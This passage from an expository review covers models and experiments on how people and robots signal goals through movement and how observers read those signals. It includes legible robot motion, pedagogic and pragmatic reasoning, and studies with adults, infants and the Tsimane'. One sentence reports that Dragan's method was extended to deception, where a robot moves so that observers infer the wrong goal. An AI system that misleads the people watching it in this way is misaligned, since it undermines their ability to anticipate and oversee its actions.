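The teacher favours examples that lead the learner to the right concept, and the learner applies Bayes' rule, assuming the teacher chose examples this way. The parameter α sets how strongly the teacher favours the most helpful examples. The teacher's equation depends on the learner's and the learner's on the teacher's, so the modeller looks for a pair of solutions that are consistent with each other. One method is to start with a guess about how the teacher chooses, calculate what the learner would infer, use that to recalculate the teacher's choices, and repeat until nothing changes, which gives a fixed point. Shafto and colleagues stress that people might arrive at it without going through these steps.

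In the footpath example, α is 1 and the observer's beliefs of 1/3, 1/5, 1/7 and so on shrink towards zero. At the fixed point, someone who is allowed to use the grass always does, so keeping to the pavement proves that the grass is off limits. The beliefs converge slowly, taking 49 levels beyond the literal observer to fall below 1%.

Shafto and colleagues give the example of a game in which a teacher has a rectangle in mind and marks points as inside or outside it. If the learner expects two inside points to be at opposite corners, the best guess is the smallest rectangle that contains both. A teacher who expects this guess should put the points at opposite corners, which justifies the learner's expectation.

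Eighteen students played the teacher. After adjusting for area, 87% of the points they placed inside a rectangle were in its corners. Two groups of learners who thought a teacher had chosen the points also drew rectangles with the inside points in the corners more often than elsewhere. Learners who chose the points themselves showed no clear preference, but the comparison with them is slightly imperfect because they also saw points in different positions.

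The calculation can have more than one fixed point. Suppose the woman decides to signal by raising a hand. She could raise her left hand for the café and her right for the library, or the other way round, and either convention would work as long as her colleague expected it. Shafto and colleagues deal with this by specifying how examples would arise if nobody were teaching, and starting the calculation there. For actions, inverse planning supplies this starting point. A walker heading for the café is already more likely to turn left, so the calculation starts with left turns favouring the café. Raising a hand brings the woman no closer to either place, so inverse planning doesn't favour either convention.

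### How many levels, and how strongly to lean

Extra levels don't always make a signal stronger. At the junction in the previous section, the literal observer's belief in the café was 0.73 after a left turn and would be 0.27 after a right turn. A pedagogic actor who wants the café and follows the proportional rule turns left with probability 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.27) = 0.73, as often as a literal actor. Adding more levels doesn't change these probabilities. The footpath is different because the grass is a clearer signal than the pavement, so an actor who may use the grass can switch to it.

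Raising α makes the actor at the junction more helpful. With α at 2, she squares the two beliefs before comparing them and turns left 88% of the time. In the park, the same change lowers the probability that she takes the pavement when the grass is open from 1/4 to 1/10. The pragmatic observer who sees her on the pavement then believes the grass is open with probability 1/11 instead of 1/5. As α goes to infinity, the actor always picks the most informative action. Milli and Dragan's drawing of the example shows this extreme, with a pedagogic person who always walks on the grass if she is allowed to. In that case, the belief that the grass is open falls to zero with a single pragmatic observer, whereas under the proportional rule it only approaches zero after many levels.

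Shafto and colleagues set α to 1 in all their predictions. They argue that always choosing the best example makes sense only if the teacher knows exactly which concepts the learner is considering and how likely the learner thinks each one is. A teacher who only tends to choose better examples also uses others that work well, and so depends less on knowing exactly what the learner thinks.

Many models use an exponential rule instead, in which the actor chooses in proportion to *e* raised to the observer's belief. Without some further weight, this rule gives odd results in the park. If the grass is off limits, a literal observer who sees someone on the grass gives the truth a probability of 0. Because *e*⁰ is 1, the actor would still walk on the forbidden grass 34% of the time. The pragmatic observer's belief after seeing pavement would be 0.34, slightly weaker evidence than the literal observer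 gets. Multiplying the beliefs by 5 before taking the exponential lowers that belief to about 0.03. The planner with κ has a more natural remedy, because its reward can include a penalty for walking where one shouldn't.

Ho and colleagues mostly stop after the first pedagogic actor and the pragmatic observer, noting that models of this kind get their predictive power from the first few levels. The park example suggests that further levels may add too little accuracy to be worthwhile. If the observer guesses whichever answer is likelier, a literal pair gets it right 75% of the time. The first pedagogic actor raises this to 87.5%, and the next one to about 92%. Each level also takes more computation, because it requires planning around all the levels below it.

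### Robots that make their goals clear

A robot can be the actor too. If it reaches for one of two bottles while a person is clearing the same table, the person needs to know early which bottle to leave alone. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguish predictable movement, which matches what someone who already knows the goal would expect, from legible movement, which lets someone who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly and confidently.

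Predictability and clarity can conflict. Reaching straight for the right-hand bottle is predictable, but if the bottles are close together, an observer can't tell which one the hand is going for until late in the movement. Curving out to the right is less predictable but shows the goal sooner. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) compares this with handwriting, which people do more carefully for a reader than in a diary.

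The calculation starts from a literal observer who expects the robot to move at low cost. For a path ξ that has so far gone from the start *S* to a point *Q*, the probability of goal *G* is

$$P(G \mid \xi) \propto P(G)\,e^{-\left[C(\xi) + C^*_G(Q) - C^*_G(S)\right]}$$

*C(ξ)* is the cost of the path so far, and *C\*_G* is the lowest cost of getting to *G* from a given point. The expression in the exponent is therefore the size of the detour, or the extra cost of going to *G* by way of this path instead of the best one. If the path is a detour of 0.5 for the right-hand bottle and 1.5 for the left-hand one, the right-hand bottle gets a probability of 0.73.

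A path's legibility score is the average probability that the observer gives to the true goal during the movement, with more weight on the early part:

$$\text{legibility} = \frac{\int P(G^* \mid \xi_t)\,f(t)\,dt}{\int f(t)\,dt}$$

*G\** is the true goal, ξₜ is the path up to time *t*, and *f(t)* is the weight, such as the time remaining. The weight serves the same purpose as the discount in belief-directed planning. The robot starts with the most efficient path and repeatedly makes small changes that raise the score.

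With two possible goals, the robot bends its path away from the one it isn't heading for, even though nobody programmed it to exaggerate. The closer together the goals are, the more it has to bend. With three goals in a row, the most legible path to the middle one is straight, because any curve would suggest a neighbouring goal.

In the two-goal example, bending the path further always raises the legibility score a little. The formula compares only the listed goals, so a wild swing to the right still counts as better evidence for the right-hand bottle than for the left-hand one, even though a person watching would start to wonder whether the robot was broken or doing something else. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, therefore limit the cost of the path, and call this limit a trust region. When the path reaches the limit, this has the same effect as subtracting a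 multiple of the cost from the legibility score, so the limit balances clarity against effort just as κ does.

Dragan and Srinivasa tested these ideas with videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human arm. They recruited 432 people online, some to rate how well a path matched their expectations and others to stop the video once they knew the goal. The curved paths averaged 6.75 on a score that combined speed and accuracy, against 5.73 for the direct paths, a small but statistically significant difference. People also found the direct paths more predictable for the dot and the human, but not for HERB. Planning around observers' expectations requires knowing what those expectations are, but when the researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach, each described a different path or gave a different reason for it. One thought its hand was so big that it would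 knock over the other object.

In another study, 297 people watched a dot follow paths with different cost limits. Legibility rose as the limit increased from 0 to 40. It didn't fall significantly at higher limits, although the researchers had predicted it would. They suspected that people were stopping the most exaggerated videos very early or waiting until the end, so they showed 90 others only the first half of the movement. These viewers were more confident about the goal when the limit was 40 than when it was 320, and less inclined to think the dot was heading for neither goal. This supports having a limit, though the researchers designed the second test only after the first hadn't shown a significant decline.

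In *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) also tested such movements in a physical task that people and a robot did together. The results suggest that predictable and legible motion improved performance and made people more comfortable with the robot. Dragan extended the method to gestures and to deception, where the robot moves to make the observer infer the wrong goal.

### Signalling without a detour

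A signal can be efficient. The robot's curved path and the shoe lesson both take extra effort, but in the park, a person who is allowed to use the grass can show it by taking a route that is just as efficient as the other. If an actor's only choice is between equally efficient routes, any κ above zero makes the more informative one better.

*Guiding Inference* (Royka, Török and Jara-Ettinger, 2023) tested whether people use such opportunities. Over eight rounds, eighty participants moved a figure through a grid to reach one of three pieces of fruit. Half the task descriptions mentioned only reaching the fruit. The others added that future participants would watch the moves one at a time and try to guess the target as quickly as possible. Every grid had several shortest paths to the target. For example, if the target was below and to the right, and another piece was straight below, moving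 right first would reveal the target without making the path longer.

Across both conditions, 94% of the paths were as short as possible, and people who were signalling took no more moves than people who weren't. The few longer paths looked like slips, such as going one square too far and coming back. But signallers chose different short paths. When Royka and colleagues gave the efficient paths to an inverse planning model, it identified the target earlier from the signallers' paths. This advantage was larger in grids where one move could reveal the target than in grids where two goals were still possible after any two efficient opening moves.

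Nobody had told the signallers to be efficient, so they seem to have preferred clear signals that required no detour. But every grid eventually offered one, so the study can't show how much extra effort people would have made if the only clear signal had required a detour. Royka and colleagues expect people to use inefficient signals when efficient ones aren't good enough. Belief-directed planning predicts the same if κ is high enough.

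An efficient signal is harder to recognise as one, because somebody who didn't care about being watched could have taken the same path by chance. Sometimes this doesn't matter. A person walking quickly behind a stranger late at night might cross the road early so that the stranger doesn't feel followed, and the stranger doesn't need to notice the courtesy. Like planting the handkerchief, crossing early is communicative but doesn't count as meaning something on Grice's account.

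In a second experiment, 41 people watched 24 of the recorded paths and rated how likely each player was to have been signalling. Their average ratings correlated at 0.65 with the share of times that the path had come from a signaller, so viewers could infer something about a player's intention from the route. But they knew beforehand that some players were signalling, which someone looking out of an office window usually wouldn't know.

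## Telling whether an action was meant to communicate

To choose between a literal and a pragmatic reading of the woman's steps, the colleague at the window needs some idea of whether she is trying to be understood. People do seem to judge this, since Bohn and Frank's participants drew weaker conclusions from a turn that looked unintentional.

There are two main accounts of how people tell whether an action was meant to communicate. One is that they respond to signals that someone is addressing them, such as eye contact, and to gestures they already know. The other is that they infer it from the movement, by asking whether it makes sense as anything other than a message.

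### Signals of address

The first account, in Csibra's (2010) *Recognizing Communicative Intentions in Infancy*, uses terms from Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's theory of communication. A communicator has an informative intention, which is to change what somebody believes, and a communicative intention, which is to make the informative intention plain to that person. People can detect the communicative intention before they know what the message is. For example, a traveller addressed by a stranger in an unfamiliar language can tell that the stranger wants to say something, but not what it is.

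Csibra argues that a simple code can convey that someone is addressing an audience, because that message is the same every time. What the person means varies endlessly, so the audience has to infer it. Csibra calls the signals in this code ostensive. Infants respond to at least three: eye contact, the slow, high-pitched speech that adults use with babies, and an adult's replies to whatever the baby does. In one experiment that Csibra describes, three-day-old babies could look at a photograph of a face looking at them or one of a face looking away, and none favoured the face looking away. This doesn't show that they took the gaze as friendly, since an animal that feared being stared at would look too. But babies a few months old also smile less once an adult breaks eye contact.

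*Natural pedagogy* (2009), by Csibra and György Gergely, bases a theory of teaching on these signals. It proposes that the signals lead infants to expect the adult to refer to something, and to assume that what they learn applies to other things of the same kind. A child who catches the adult's eye before the shoe lesson would expect the knot to work on other shoes. The signals also appear to change how infants interpret an action. *Nonverbal Action Interpretation Guides Novel Word Disambiguation in 12-Month-Olds* found that infants connected a new word with an object that an adult grasped in an ostensive context, but not with one grasped for a practical purpose.

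Eye contact doesn't show which movement is meant to communicate. If a friend walks over, looks at someone and waves, the friend's legs are moving as well as the hand. One explanation is that people pick out the hand because they already know what a wave is. But Royka, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication*, point out that adults also recognise unfamiliar gestures as communicative, even without eye contact.

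Sometimes people can't tell whether an action was meant to communicate, even when it includes eye contact and a familiar gesture. In *I Know You Know I'm Signaling*, Royka, Schouwstra and colleagues recall an episode of the sitcom *Seinfeld* in which a waitress looks at her customers while scratching her cheek with her middle finger. The customers argue about whether she insulted them, because an itch would explain the movement just as well.

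### Ruling out physical goals

The second account starts from that kind of doubt. Royka, Chen and colleagues propose that people expect a communicative action to make it clear, quickly, that it has no physical goal. Their model extends inverse planning. It takes the probability of the movement *a* under each possible physical goal *g*, weights it by how likely that goal is, and adds up the results:

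$$P(a \mid \text{physical}) = \sum_{g} P(a \mid g)\,P(g)$$

The smaller this sum, the more the movement looks like a signal. To get an actual probability, an observer also needs a prior π that the person is signalling and the probability that someone who is signalling would move this way:

$$P(\text{signal} \mid a) = \frac{\pi\,P(a \mid \text{signal})}{\pi\,P(a \mid \text{signal}) + (1-\pi)\,P(a \mid \text{physical})}$$

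Suppose the woman crosses an open lawn in a wide loop, and is equally likely to be going to the café, the library or the park. The probability that she would walk this loop is 0.02 if she wants the café and 0.005 if she wants either of the others, so the average is 0.01. Suppose also that the prior probability of signalling is 0.1, and that someone signalling would walk this loop with probability 0.2. Multiplying each prior by the probability of the loop gives 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 for signalling and 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for a physical goal, so the probability that she is signalling is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.009), or about 0.69.

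If a wall blocks the direct way to the café, the loop becomes the sensible route there, with a probability of 0.89. Its probability stays at 0.005 for each of the other two places. The average over the three places is now 0.3, the score for a physical goal is 0.27, and the probability of signalling falls to 0.07. Even this is probably too high, because a woman who wanted to be recognised as signalling would be unlikely to choose a loop that the wall already explains. The loop's probability under signalling should therefore fall as well.

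The answer also depends heavily on the prior. Without the wall, a prior of 0.5 gives a probability of 0.95 that the person is signalling, and a prior of 0.01 gives only 0.17. Eye contact can raise the prior. If people are five times as likely to look up at the window when they are signalling, a glance raises the prior from 0.1 to 0.36, and the loop then raises the probability to 0.92. With the wall, the same glance and loop give only 0.27. The two accounts are therefore compatible, and Csibra accepts that people can also infer from the context that somebody is communicating.

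### Rare, inefficient and repeated movements

An inefficient movement isn't necessarily a good signal, because people also zigzag, take wrong turnings and go back for their keys when they are pursuing physical goals. Royka, Chen and colleagues call a movement rare if people hardly ever make it while pursuing such a goal. A thumbs-up takes almost no effort, but it is rare in this sense because people hardly ever put a hand in that position when handling objects.

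A person can easily make an ordinary movement unusual by repeating it. Suppose someone with a physical goal turns round and walks back one time in ten, while someone who is signalling does so half the time. Each turn multiplies the odds of signalling by five. If the probability of signalling starts at 0.1, it rises to 0.36 after one turn, 0.74 after two and 0.93 after three. Someone might turn back once because they forgot their keys, but few physical goals would explain walking back and forth over the same ground without changing anything.

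This calculation treats each turn as independently surprising, which isn't always right. Somebody pacing during a phone call turns round repeatedly, so after the first turn the others are hardly surprising. The observer has to include pacing among the things people do without an audience. An itch similarly explains why someone scratches repeatedly.

### Tests with a walker on an island

In the first three of their seven studies, Royka, Chen and colleagues showed people a moving dot that stood for an anthropologist on an island. She was either doing jobs there or trying to communicate with a helicopter overhead. Participants rated how likely she was to be communicating, from 1 to 7.

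The first study used 23 paths and scored each one by how much of the walking was unnecessary:

$$r = 1 - \frac{\text{shortest distance from start to end}}{\text{distance walked}}$$

This score correlated with the average ratings at 0.80, and at 0.87 in a replication. It measures inefficiency, which is only a rough proxy for rarity. Anyone who ends up where they started gets the maximum score of 1, whether they went out and back once or twice. The second study therefore varied the number of repetitions while keeping the total distance the same, and ratings rose by about 1.4 points per repetition.

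The third study resembles the example of the wall. Participants saw 12 paths both on open ground and between lakes that forced the anthropologist to walk that way. The average rating was 4.64 on open ground and 2.99 between the lakes, and a replication gave 4.92 and 3.06. The movements were identical in both settings, so participants can't have been responding to the path's shape alone.

Participants may have called the strange paths communicative only because they couldn't think of another reason for them. To check this, the researchers showed the first study's videos to other people without mentioning communication, and asked them to explain each path and rate how hard it was to explain. The difficulty ratings barely correlated with the score for unnecessary walking (0.10). In the replication the correlation was 0.38, with a 95% interval of 0.14 to 0.83, so a lack of other explanations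 may have partly influenced participants' judgments.

The full model, which sums over physical goals, correlated with the ratings at 0.77. This is no better than the simple score for unnecessary walking, so these paths don't show that people distinguish rare movements from merely inefficient ones. The model's largest errors were underestimating how communicative people found paths that retraced themselves to the start, and overestimating this for roundabout paths that stayed in one part of the island. Without these two kinds of path, the correlation was 0.90.

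Royka, Chen and colleagues suggest that both errors depend on how quickly a movement starts to look pointless. The predictions used only the model's final result for each path, whereas people may rate a movement as more communicative if it soon looks pointless and less so if it could pass for an ordinary walk until near the end. This explanation fits their theory, but they arrived at it by examining the errors, so it needs to be tested on new paths.

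The participants also had an unusually high prior expectation of communication, because the instructions said that the anthropologist would be communicating in about half the videos. The ratings show which paths look more like signals than others, but not how often people would suspect a signal from a stranger crossing a lawn.

### Hand movements in the United States and Bolivia

The other four studies used videos of a woman who stopped stirring a bowl to make a hand movement, such as moving her hair aside or wiping her hands. In the "basic" version, the movement had an obvious purpose. The "rare" version shifted the movement to a place where it could achieve nothing, the "repetitive" version showed the basic movement three times, and a fourth version combined both changes. The videos never showed her eyes.

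With American participants, making the movement rare raised communicativeness ratings by about 1.6 points out of 7, and repeating it raised them by 0.8 points with one actress and 1.3 with another. Ratings of how weird the movements looked followed a different pattern, and participants found all the versions about equally unfamiliar as gestures. This makes it less likely that they were just picking out odd movements or ones that resembled familiar gestures.

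The researchers then worked with the Tsimane', who farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon, and with residents of San Borja, the nearest market town. In one study, people saw the basic version next to a changed one and chose the one in which the woman was communicating. In another, they judged from a single video whether someone else was in the room. In the last, they explained in their own words what she was doing.

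| Response | Tsimane' | San Borja | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the rare version over the basic one | 56–58% | 61% | 84% |
| Chose the repetitive version over the basic one | 61–63% | 76% | 91% |
| Inferred a second person from the rare and repetitive version | 79% | not tested | 95% |
| Explained the rare and repetitive version as communication | 62% | not tested | 81% |

Guessing would give 50% in the first two rows, so the Tsimane' preference was real but small. The question about a second person produced a clearer result, with 32% of Tsimane' participants inferring that somebody else was there when they saw the basic version and 79% when they saw the changed version. The last row leaves out answers that only described the movement or fitted neither category, which made up 37% of the American answers. Royka and colleagues warn against reading much into the differences between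 groups, because people in different places may have understood the task differently.

### What infants make of pointless movements

If people detect signals by using their ordinary understanding of goals, the ability might appear early, since infants already expect people to act efficiently. In *Infants are sensitive to the social signaling value of shared inefficient behaviors*, Bas and Mascaro (2023) showed 32 infants aged 15 months animations of two characters walking through a maze. Both took long, winding paths, but only one had a shorter route available. A third character either watched both or followed each along its path. The infants then saw the third character approach one of the two.

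When the third character had only watched, infants looked longer if it approached the inefficient one (17.5 seconds against 10.1), which suggests that they expected it to prefer the efficient one. When it had followed both, they looked longer if it approached the efficient one (21.4 seconds against 14.0). Copying a detour is better evidence of a bond when the detour is needless, because anybody would take a necessary one.

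So infants draw social conclusions from pointless movements and take the available routes into account. This doesn't show that they take the movements as messages, and Bas and Mascaro say they know of no evidence that they do. The nearest result they cite is an experiment by Hirai and colleagues, in which ten-month-olds remembered what an object looked like if an adult held it out to them with an exaggerated movement that no obstacle explained, but not if the adult held it out in another direction. The infants seem to have relied on both the movement and a sign of who it was for.

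### How people make their signals recognisable

If observers look for movements that no physical goal explains, people who want to communicate should make such movements. Royka, Schouwstra and colleagues model this with a person who can move up twice, down twice, up and back, or down and back. The first observer they model assumes that someone with a physical goal always takes the shortest path, that someone with a message picks one of the four paths at random, and that both kinds of person are equally common.

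When every physical goal is at the top, only going up twice is ambiguous. This observer gives it a 1/5 chance of being a message and is certain that the other three movements are messages. When there are goals at the top and bottom, both straight movements are ambiguous, and each has a 1/3 chance of being a message if the two places are equally likely. The observer is then certain only that the movements that double back are messages. A person who chooses in proportion to these beliefs doubles back 3/4 of the time.

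The researchers tested both situations in a computer game. Participants moved a robot arm over buttons to fly a spaceship, and whenever an alarm sounded they had to alert a partner who could see the arm but not the buttons. The partner was imaginary, so participants couldn't learn from its reactions. When buttons were only in the top half of the screen, 69% of the signals from 78 participants stayed entirely in the bottom half. When buttons covered the whole screen, another 77 participants made about ten more back-and-forth movements during alarm periods than at other times. Repetition was already common in the first game, where 85% of the signals in the empty half included it, so people seem to repeat movements even when moving away from the buttons would be enough.

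Surprise can also show which part of a movement is meant to communicate. In *Expectation violations signal goals in novel human communication*, Buidze, Sommer and colleagues (2025) had pairs of people play a game on a grid. The sender had to reach her own goal by a path that also showed the receiver where his was. In the researchers' model, the receiver expects a moving token to continue in the same direction and least expects it to reverse. He also expects it to head for the sender's goal. The surprise of a step is minus the logarithm of its probability, so a step with probability 1/2 has a surprise of 1 bit and one with probability 1/16 has 4 bits. The model's sender chooses surprising steps on the way to the receiver's goal, while keeping the path short, and then heads straight for her own.

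In two samples totaling 120 people, senders mostly stepped off their route into the receiver's goal and back out. Receivers then found the right square about 87% of the time. When the sender passed through the square without turning back, receivers found it only 42% of the time in one sample and 29% in the other. The layouts may explain part of this gap, because senders passed through more often when the receiver's goal lay on their direct route, and a goal there is harder to point out.

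The full model described about 80% of the senders better than versions with only one kind of expectation did. The study didn't compare it with a model in which the sender plans around a receiver's inferences about goals, so it can't show that surprise is the better explanation. Receivers' pupils also widened more at steps the model rated as surprising, but pupils widen at unexpected events in general. Both players also knew the path contained a message, so the surprise only had to show where in the path the message was.

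### Messages left in objects

People can understand a broom propped across a doorway as a request not to go in, even though anyone could move it and whoever put it there has left. In *The Social Representation of the Physical World* (2023), Lopez-Brau describes work with Julian Jara-Ettinger on how people understand such objects. Somebody who wanted to stop people physically would have used something heavier, so the broom makes more sense if the person who put it there expected others to work out what they wanted and respect it.

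The model follows the same steps as the pedagogic actor and pragmatic observer. A literal passer-by considers only rewards and costs, and someone who plans around this passer-by has to pile up enough objects to make the door not worth the trouble. A pragmatic passer-by also asks what the person who placed the objects wanted, and chooses by

$$U(a) = R(a) - C(a) + \varphi\,P(\text{the other person wants } a)$$

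where φ is how much the passer-by cares about the other person's wishes. Suppose someone prefers door B to door A by 3 points, and moving a broom away from B costs 1. With φ at zero, B is worth 2 and A is worth 0, so they move the broom. If φ is 10 and they are 90% sure that the other person wants them to use A, then A is worth 9 and B only 3. One broom is enough.

Eighty people judged scenes in which a farmer had put boulders in front of some pomegranates. Half were told that passing hikers would realise the farmer had put them there, and half that hikers would think the boulders were natural. Everyone rated how much the farmer thought hikers liked pomegranates, and the first group also rated how cooperative the farmer thought hikers were. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the average ratings. Leaving the trouble that boulders caused hikers out of the model lowered the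 correlation to 0.29, while leaving out the farmer's effort lowered it only to 0.91.

In other experiments, participants saw photographs of doors with a plant, a chair or another everyday object. When the object stood in the doorway, 87.5% thought somebody was telling them to stay out, compared with 60% when it stood beside the door, which wasn't significantly different from chance. Tsimane' participants answered similarly (86% and 30%). For traffic cones and other objects that people already use as barriers, the position hardly mattered (100% and 93%). These results are consistent with people reasoning about the effort involved when an object isn't a familiar signal, and otherwise relying on convention.

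These experiments provide less evidence about how people notice a message in the first place. The questions presupposed that someone was trying to communicate, and in the model, someone always places the objects on purpose. A football in front of a door is also in the way, but it may have rolled there. To allow for this, an observer would have to add accidents to the alternatives, just as the colleague adds walls and forgotten keys.

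### An observer who stays unsure

Summing over physical goals works best when an action is either practical or communicative. Royka, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that many actions are both. The adult in the shoe lesson is also tying the shoe, and a robot that curves its reach to show which bottle it wants still picks up the bottle. A signal that didn't make the action less efficient would look like ordinary behaviour. In such cases, the observer has to compare a literal actor with a pedagogic actor who has the same possible goals.

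The observer doesn't have to choose between them. With a prior probability *w* that the person is a pedagogic actor, the observer can calculate how likely the action is for each kind of actor, update *w* by Bayes' rule to *w'*, and average the two readings:

$$P(g \mid a) = w'\,P_{\text{pragmatic}}(g \mid a) + (1-w')\,P_{\text{literal}}(g \mid a)$$

When the woman drifts to the left of the path, the literal reading gives the café a probability of 0.58 and the pragmatic reading 0.75. If the colleague initially thinks there is a 50% chance that she is signalling, averaging the two readings gives 0.66. Averaging reduces the error if the colleague has misjudged her, but it also weakens the conclusion when she is signalling.

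An observer who sees her drift left learns almost nothing about which kind of actor she is. A literal actor drifts left 44% of the time when she wants the café and 32% when she wants the library. For a pedagogic actor, the figures are 59% and 20%. Averaged over the two goals, the rate is 38% for a literal actor and 39.5% for a pedagogic one, so seeing the drift raises the probability that she is pedagogic only from 0.50 to 0.51. A pedagogic actor drifts left more often when it helps and less often when it would mislead, and these differences nearly cancel out for an observer who doesn't know the goal.

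The colleague learns more by seeing where she ends up. If she drifts left and then goes into the café, the probabilities to compare are 59% if she was signalling and 44% if she wasn't, and the probability that she was signalling rises to 0.57. After five such walks it would be 0.81, if nothing else, such as a habit of keeping left, explains the drift.

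## Experiments with people who show and people who watch

A model of how the woman signals could be right even if the model of how her colleague reads the signal is wrong, or vice versa, so researchers need data from both people who act and people who watch. They also need a literal model for comparison, because every pragmatic model contains an ordinary planning model that may account for most of its fit to the data.

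The two models must also make different predictions about something the researchers measure. When the woman drifts left, a literal observer gives the café a probability of 0.58 and a pragmatic observer gives it 0.75. If a researcher only asks the colleague to guess where she is going, the answer should be the café under both models. The researcher would learn more by asking how sure the colleague is, or by finding a movement that leaves a literal observer at 50/50.

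### Doing a task and showing it

*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) compared people just doing a task with people showing it to somebody. In the first of two experiments, 59 people moved through a small grid to one of three goals. The doing group earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, and the showing group earned one if a partner who watched their moves did well at the task.

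One goal was up and to the right, and another was in the lower right corner. A player could reach the upper goal by going right first or up first. The two routes were equally long, but going up first was clearer because someone heading for the corner might also go right first. For this goal and one of the others, the showing group took the clearer route on an average of 1.8 out of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for the doing group. The showing group did this even though their partner would see where they ended up anyway.

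The model predicted no difference between the groups when the goal was in the corner. But players in the showing group changed direction more than once on an average of 0.83 out of 3 trials, compared with 0.26 in the doing group. The researchers suggested afterwards that the players in the showing group may have wanted to look as if they were heading directly for the corner.

The second experiment gave players more to communicate. The grid had orange, purple and blue tiles. Stepping on a colour was either safe or lost the player 2 points, so there were eight possible sets of rules. White tiles were always safe, and reaching the yellow tile earned 10 points and ended the round. After some practice, 58 people played one round under each set of rules, knowing which colours were safe. The 29 people in the showing group also knew that somebody else would watch their moves without seeing the points,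 and would then play on a different grid. If the grid were the same, the watcher could copy the path without learning anything about the colours.

The doing group took efficient routes to the yellow tile. The showing group visited a greater variety of safe colours, and tended to stay on safe coloured tiles when they could have used white ones. They also returned to places they had already visited, 1.38 times on average compared with 0.10 in the doing group. The game did not deduct points for the extra steps these signals took, and the two groups won about the same number of points.

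In *Communication in Action*, Ho and colleagues analysed the same recordings, so this isn't an independent set of players. They fitted the instrumental planner and the belief-directed planner to each person. The belief-directed planner has three more adjustable parameters, and extra parameters improve a fit even when they describe nothing real. The researchers measured improvement as twice the gain in log-likelihood, and three useless parameters would raise that by about 3. The average improvement was 3.5 in the doing group, which could easily be chance, and 13.5 in the showing group.

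The instrumental planner still did worse when the researchers let it become more random to fit the showing group's wandering, which suggests that the wandering was not mere carelessness. Ho and colleagues had found a similar pattern in 2018, when they analysed each set of rules separately. Adding the observer's beliefs significantly improved the fit under seven of the eight sets of rules for the showing group, but under only one for the doing group.

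The fitted value of κ, the weight on informing the observer, averaged 5.3 in the showing group and 2.6 in the doing group. The 2.6 doesn't mean that the doing group was signalling too, because if the observer in the model learns almost nothing from a player's moves, κ hardly affects the path, and a high value can fit as well as a low one.

### What viewers learned from the recordings

The 58 players produced 464 recordings, which Ho and colleagues showed to new participants. Each viewer watched one recording and judged whether each colour was safe. The instructions told half of the viewers that the player knew someone was watching and was trying to show which colours were safe. The other half read nothing about the player's intentions. Two viewers from each group judged each recording, for a total of about 1,850 viewers. Because the researchers varied the recording and the instructions separately,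 they could measure the effect of each.

Watching a recording of someone from the showing group multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.5, while reading that the player was communicating multiplied them by only 1.14. For example, if a viewer would otherwise be right 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1. A recording from the showing group would raise them to 4.5 to 1, or 82%, and reading that the player was communicating would raise them to 3.4 to 1, or 77%.

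On a scale from 0 to 100, recordings from the showing group raised viewers' confidence by 3.3 points, and the instruction raised it by 3.6. Believing that a player was teaching therefore raised viewers' confidence about as much as watching someone who really was teaching, but it improved their accuracy much less.

The instruction was false for half of the viewers who read it, because they were watching someone from the doing group. The researchers found no sign that it helped these viewers less than the others. But the instruction's effect on accuracy was small and barely statistically significant, so the researchers could easily have missed such a difference.

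### Taking a risk to make a point

Ho and colleagues designed their next experiment so that signalling would lose people points. Eighty people crossed a grid to a yellow tile worth 50 points, losing 1 point for each step and 10 for landing on a red tile. A player who stepped off a green tile sometimes jumped over the next tile. This happened three times out of four in rounds with strong green tiles, and one time out of four in rounds with weak ones. Everyone knew which kind they had. The 41 people in the showing group also won or lost 50 points depending on whether a partner who watched them could tell if the tiles were strong or weak.

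A player can show that the tiles are strong by jumping repeatedly where it is safe, so that the partner can count how often the jumps succeed. The player can also try to jump over a red tile, but this works only if the partner thinks about what the player is trying to do.

Suppose a red tile lies in front of a green one, and walking round the red tile loses the player 4 extra points. Trying to jump over it loses 2.5 points on average if the green tile is strong and 7.5 if it is weak, so jumping makes sense only if the green tile is strong. Suppose the player tries to jump and lands on the red tile. An observer who considers only this outcome puts the probability that the green tile is strong at 0.25, because failure is three times as likely with a weak tile. An observer who also considers the player's choice, with β at 0.5, expects 68% of players to try the jump if the tile is strong and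 15% if it is weak. This observer puts the probability at 0.60.

Ho and colleagues simulated players planning for each of these two observers. Both simulated players jumped more often than someone who was just playing, but only the one planning for an observer who considers choices took more risky jumps. Among the human participants, the showing group made 0.71 more jumps per round than the doing group, and the odds that a jump was risky were about 2.7 times as high. The showing group seems to have relied on their partner's theory of mind, as belief-directed planning assumes.

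Belief-directed planning improved the fit by an average of 32 in the showing group and 4.5 in the doing group. Chance would again give about 3. The improvement in the doing group was small but statistically significant. Nobody had asked these players to communicate, so the model probably also fits movement habits unrelated to signalling.

Another 320 people watched the recordings and judged whether the green tiles were strong or weak. Watching the showing group multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.5. (The paper's text gives 2.31, but its regression coefficient of 0.90 corresponds to 2.46.) Half the viewers read that the player was trying to show them the answer, and this had no detectable effect on their accuracy. Neither the group they watched nor this instruction changed their confidence.

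The lack of an effect is only weak evidence against pragmatic observers. When the researchers ran their literal and pragmatic observer models on the recordings, they found no sign that the instruction should have mattered much, so the experiment was a poor test of which model people resemble. Ho and colleagues point out that viewers had only two possibilities instead of eight, and suggest that the difference between the two kinds of recording left little room for interpretation to matter.

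### Children and the blicket

An adult's apparent intention has a larger effect in some experiments with children. Butler and Markman (2010), in *Pedagogical Cues Influence Children's Inductive Inference and Exploratory Play*, taught three- and four-year-olds to call a small wooden block a "blicket". Later, while tidying up, an experimenter either said "Look, watch this!" and placed the block on some paperclips, or seemed to drop it on them and said "Oops!" The block was magnetic, so paperclips stuck to it either way. The child then had a minute to play with ten blocks that looked the same but weren't magnetic. A child who expected all blickets to be magnetic should have kept trying to pick up paperclips with them.

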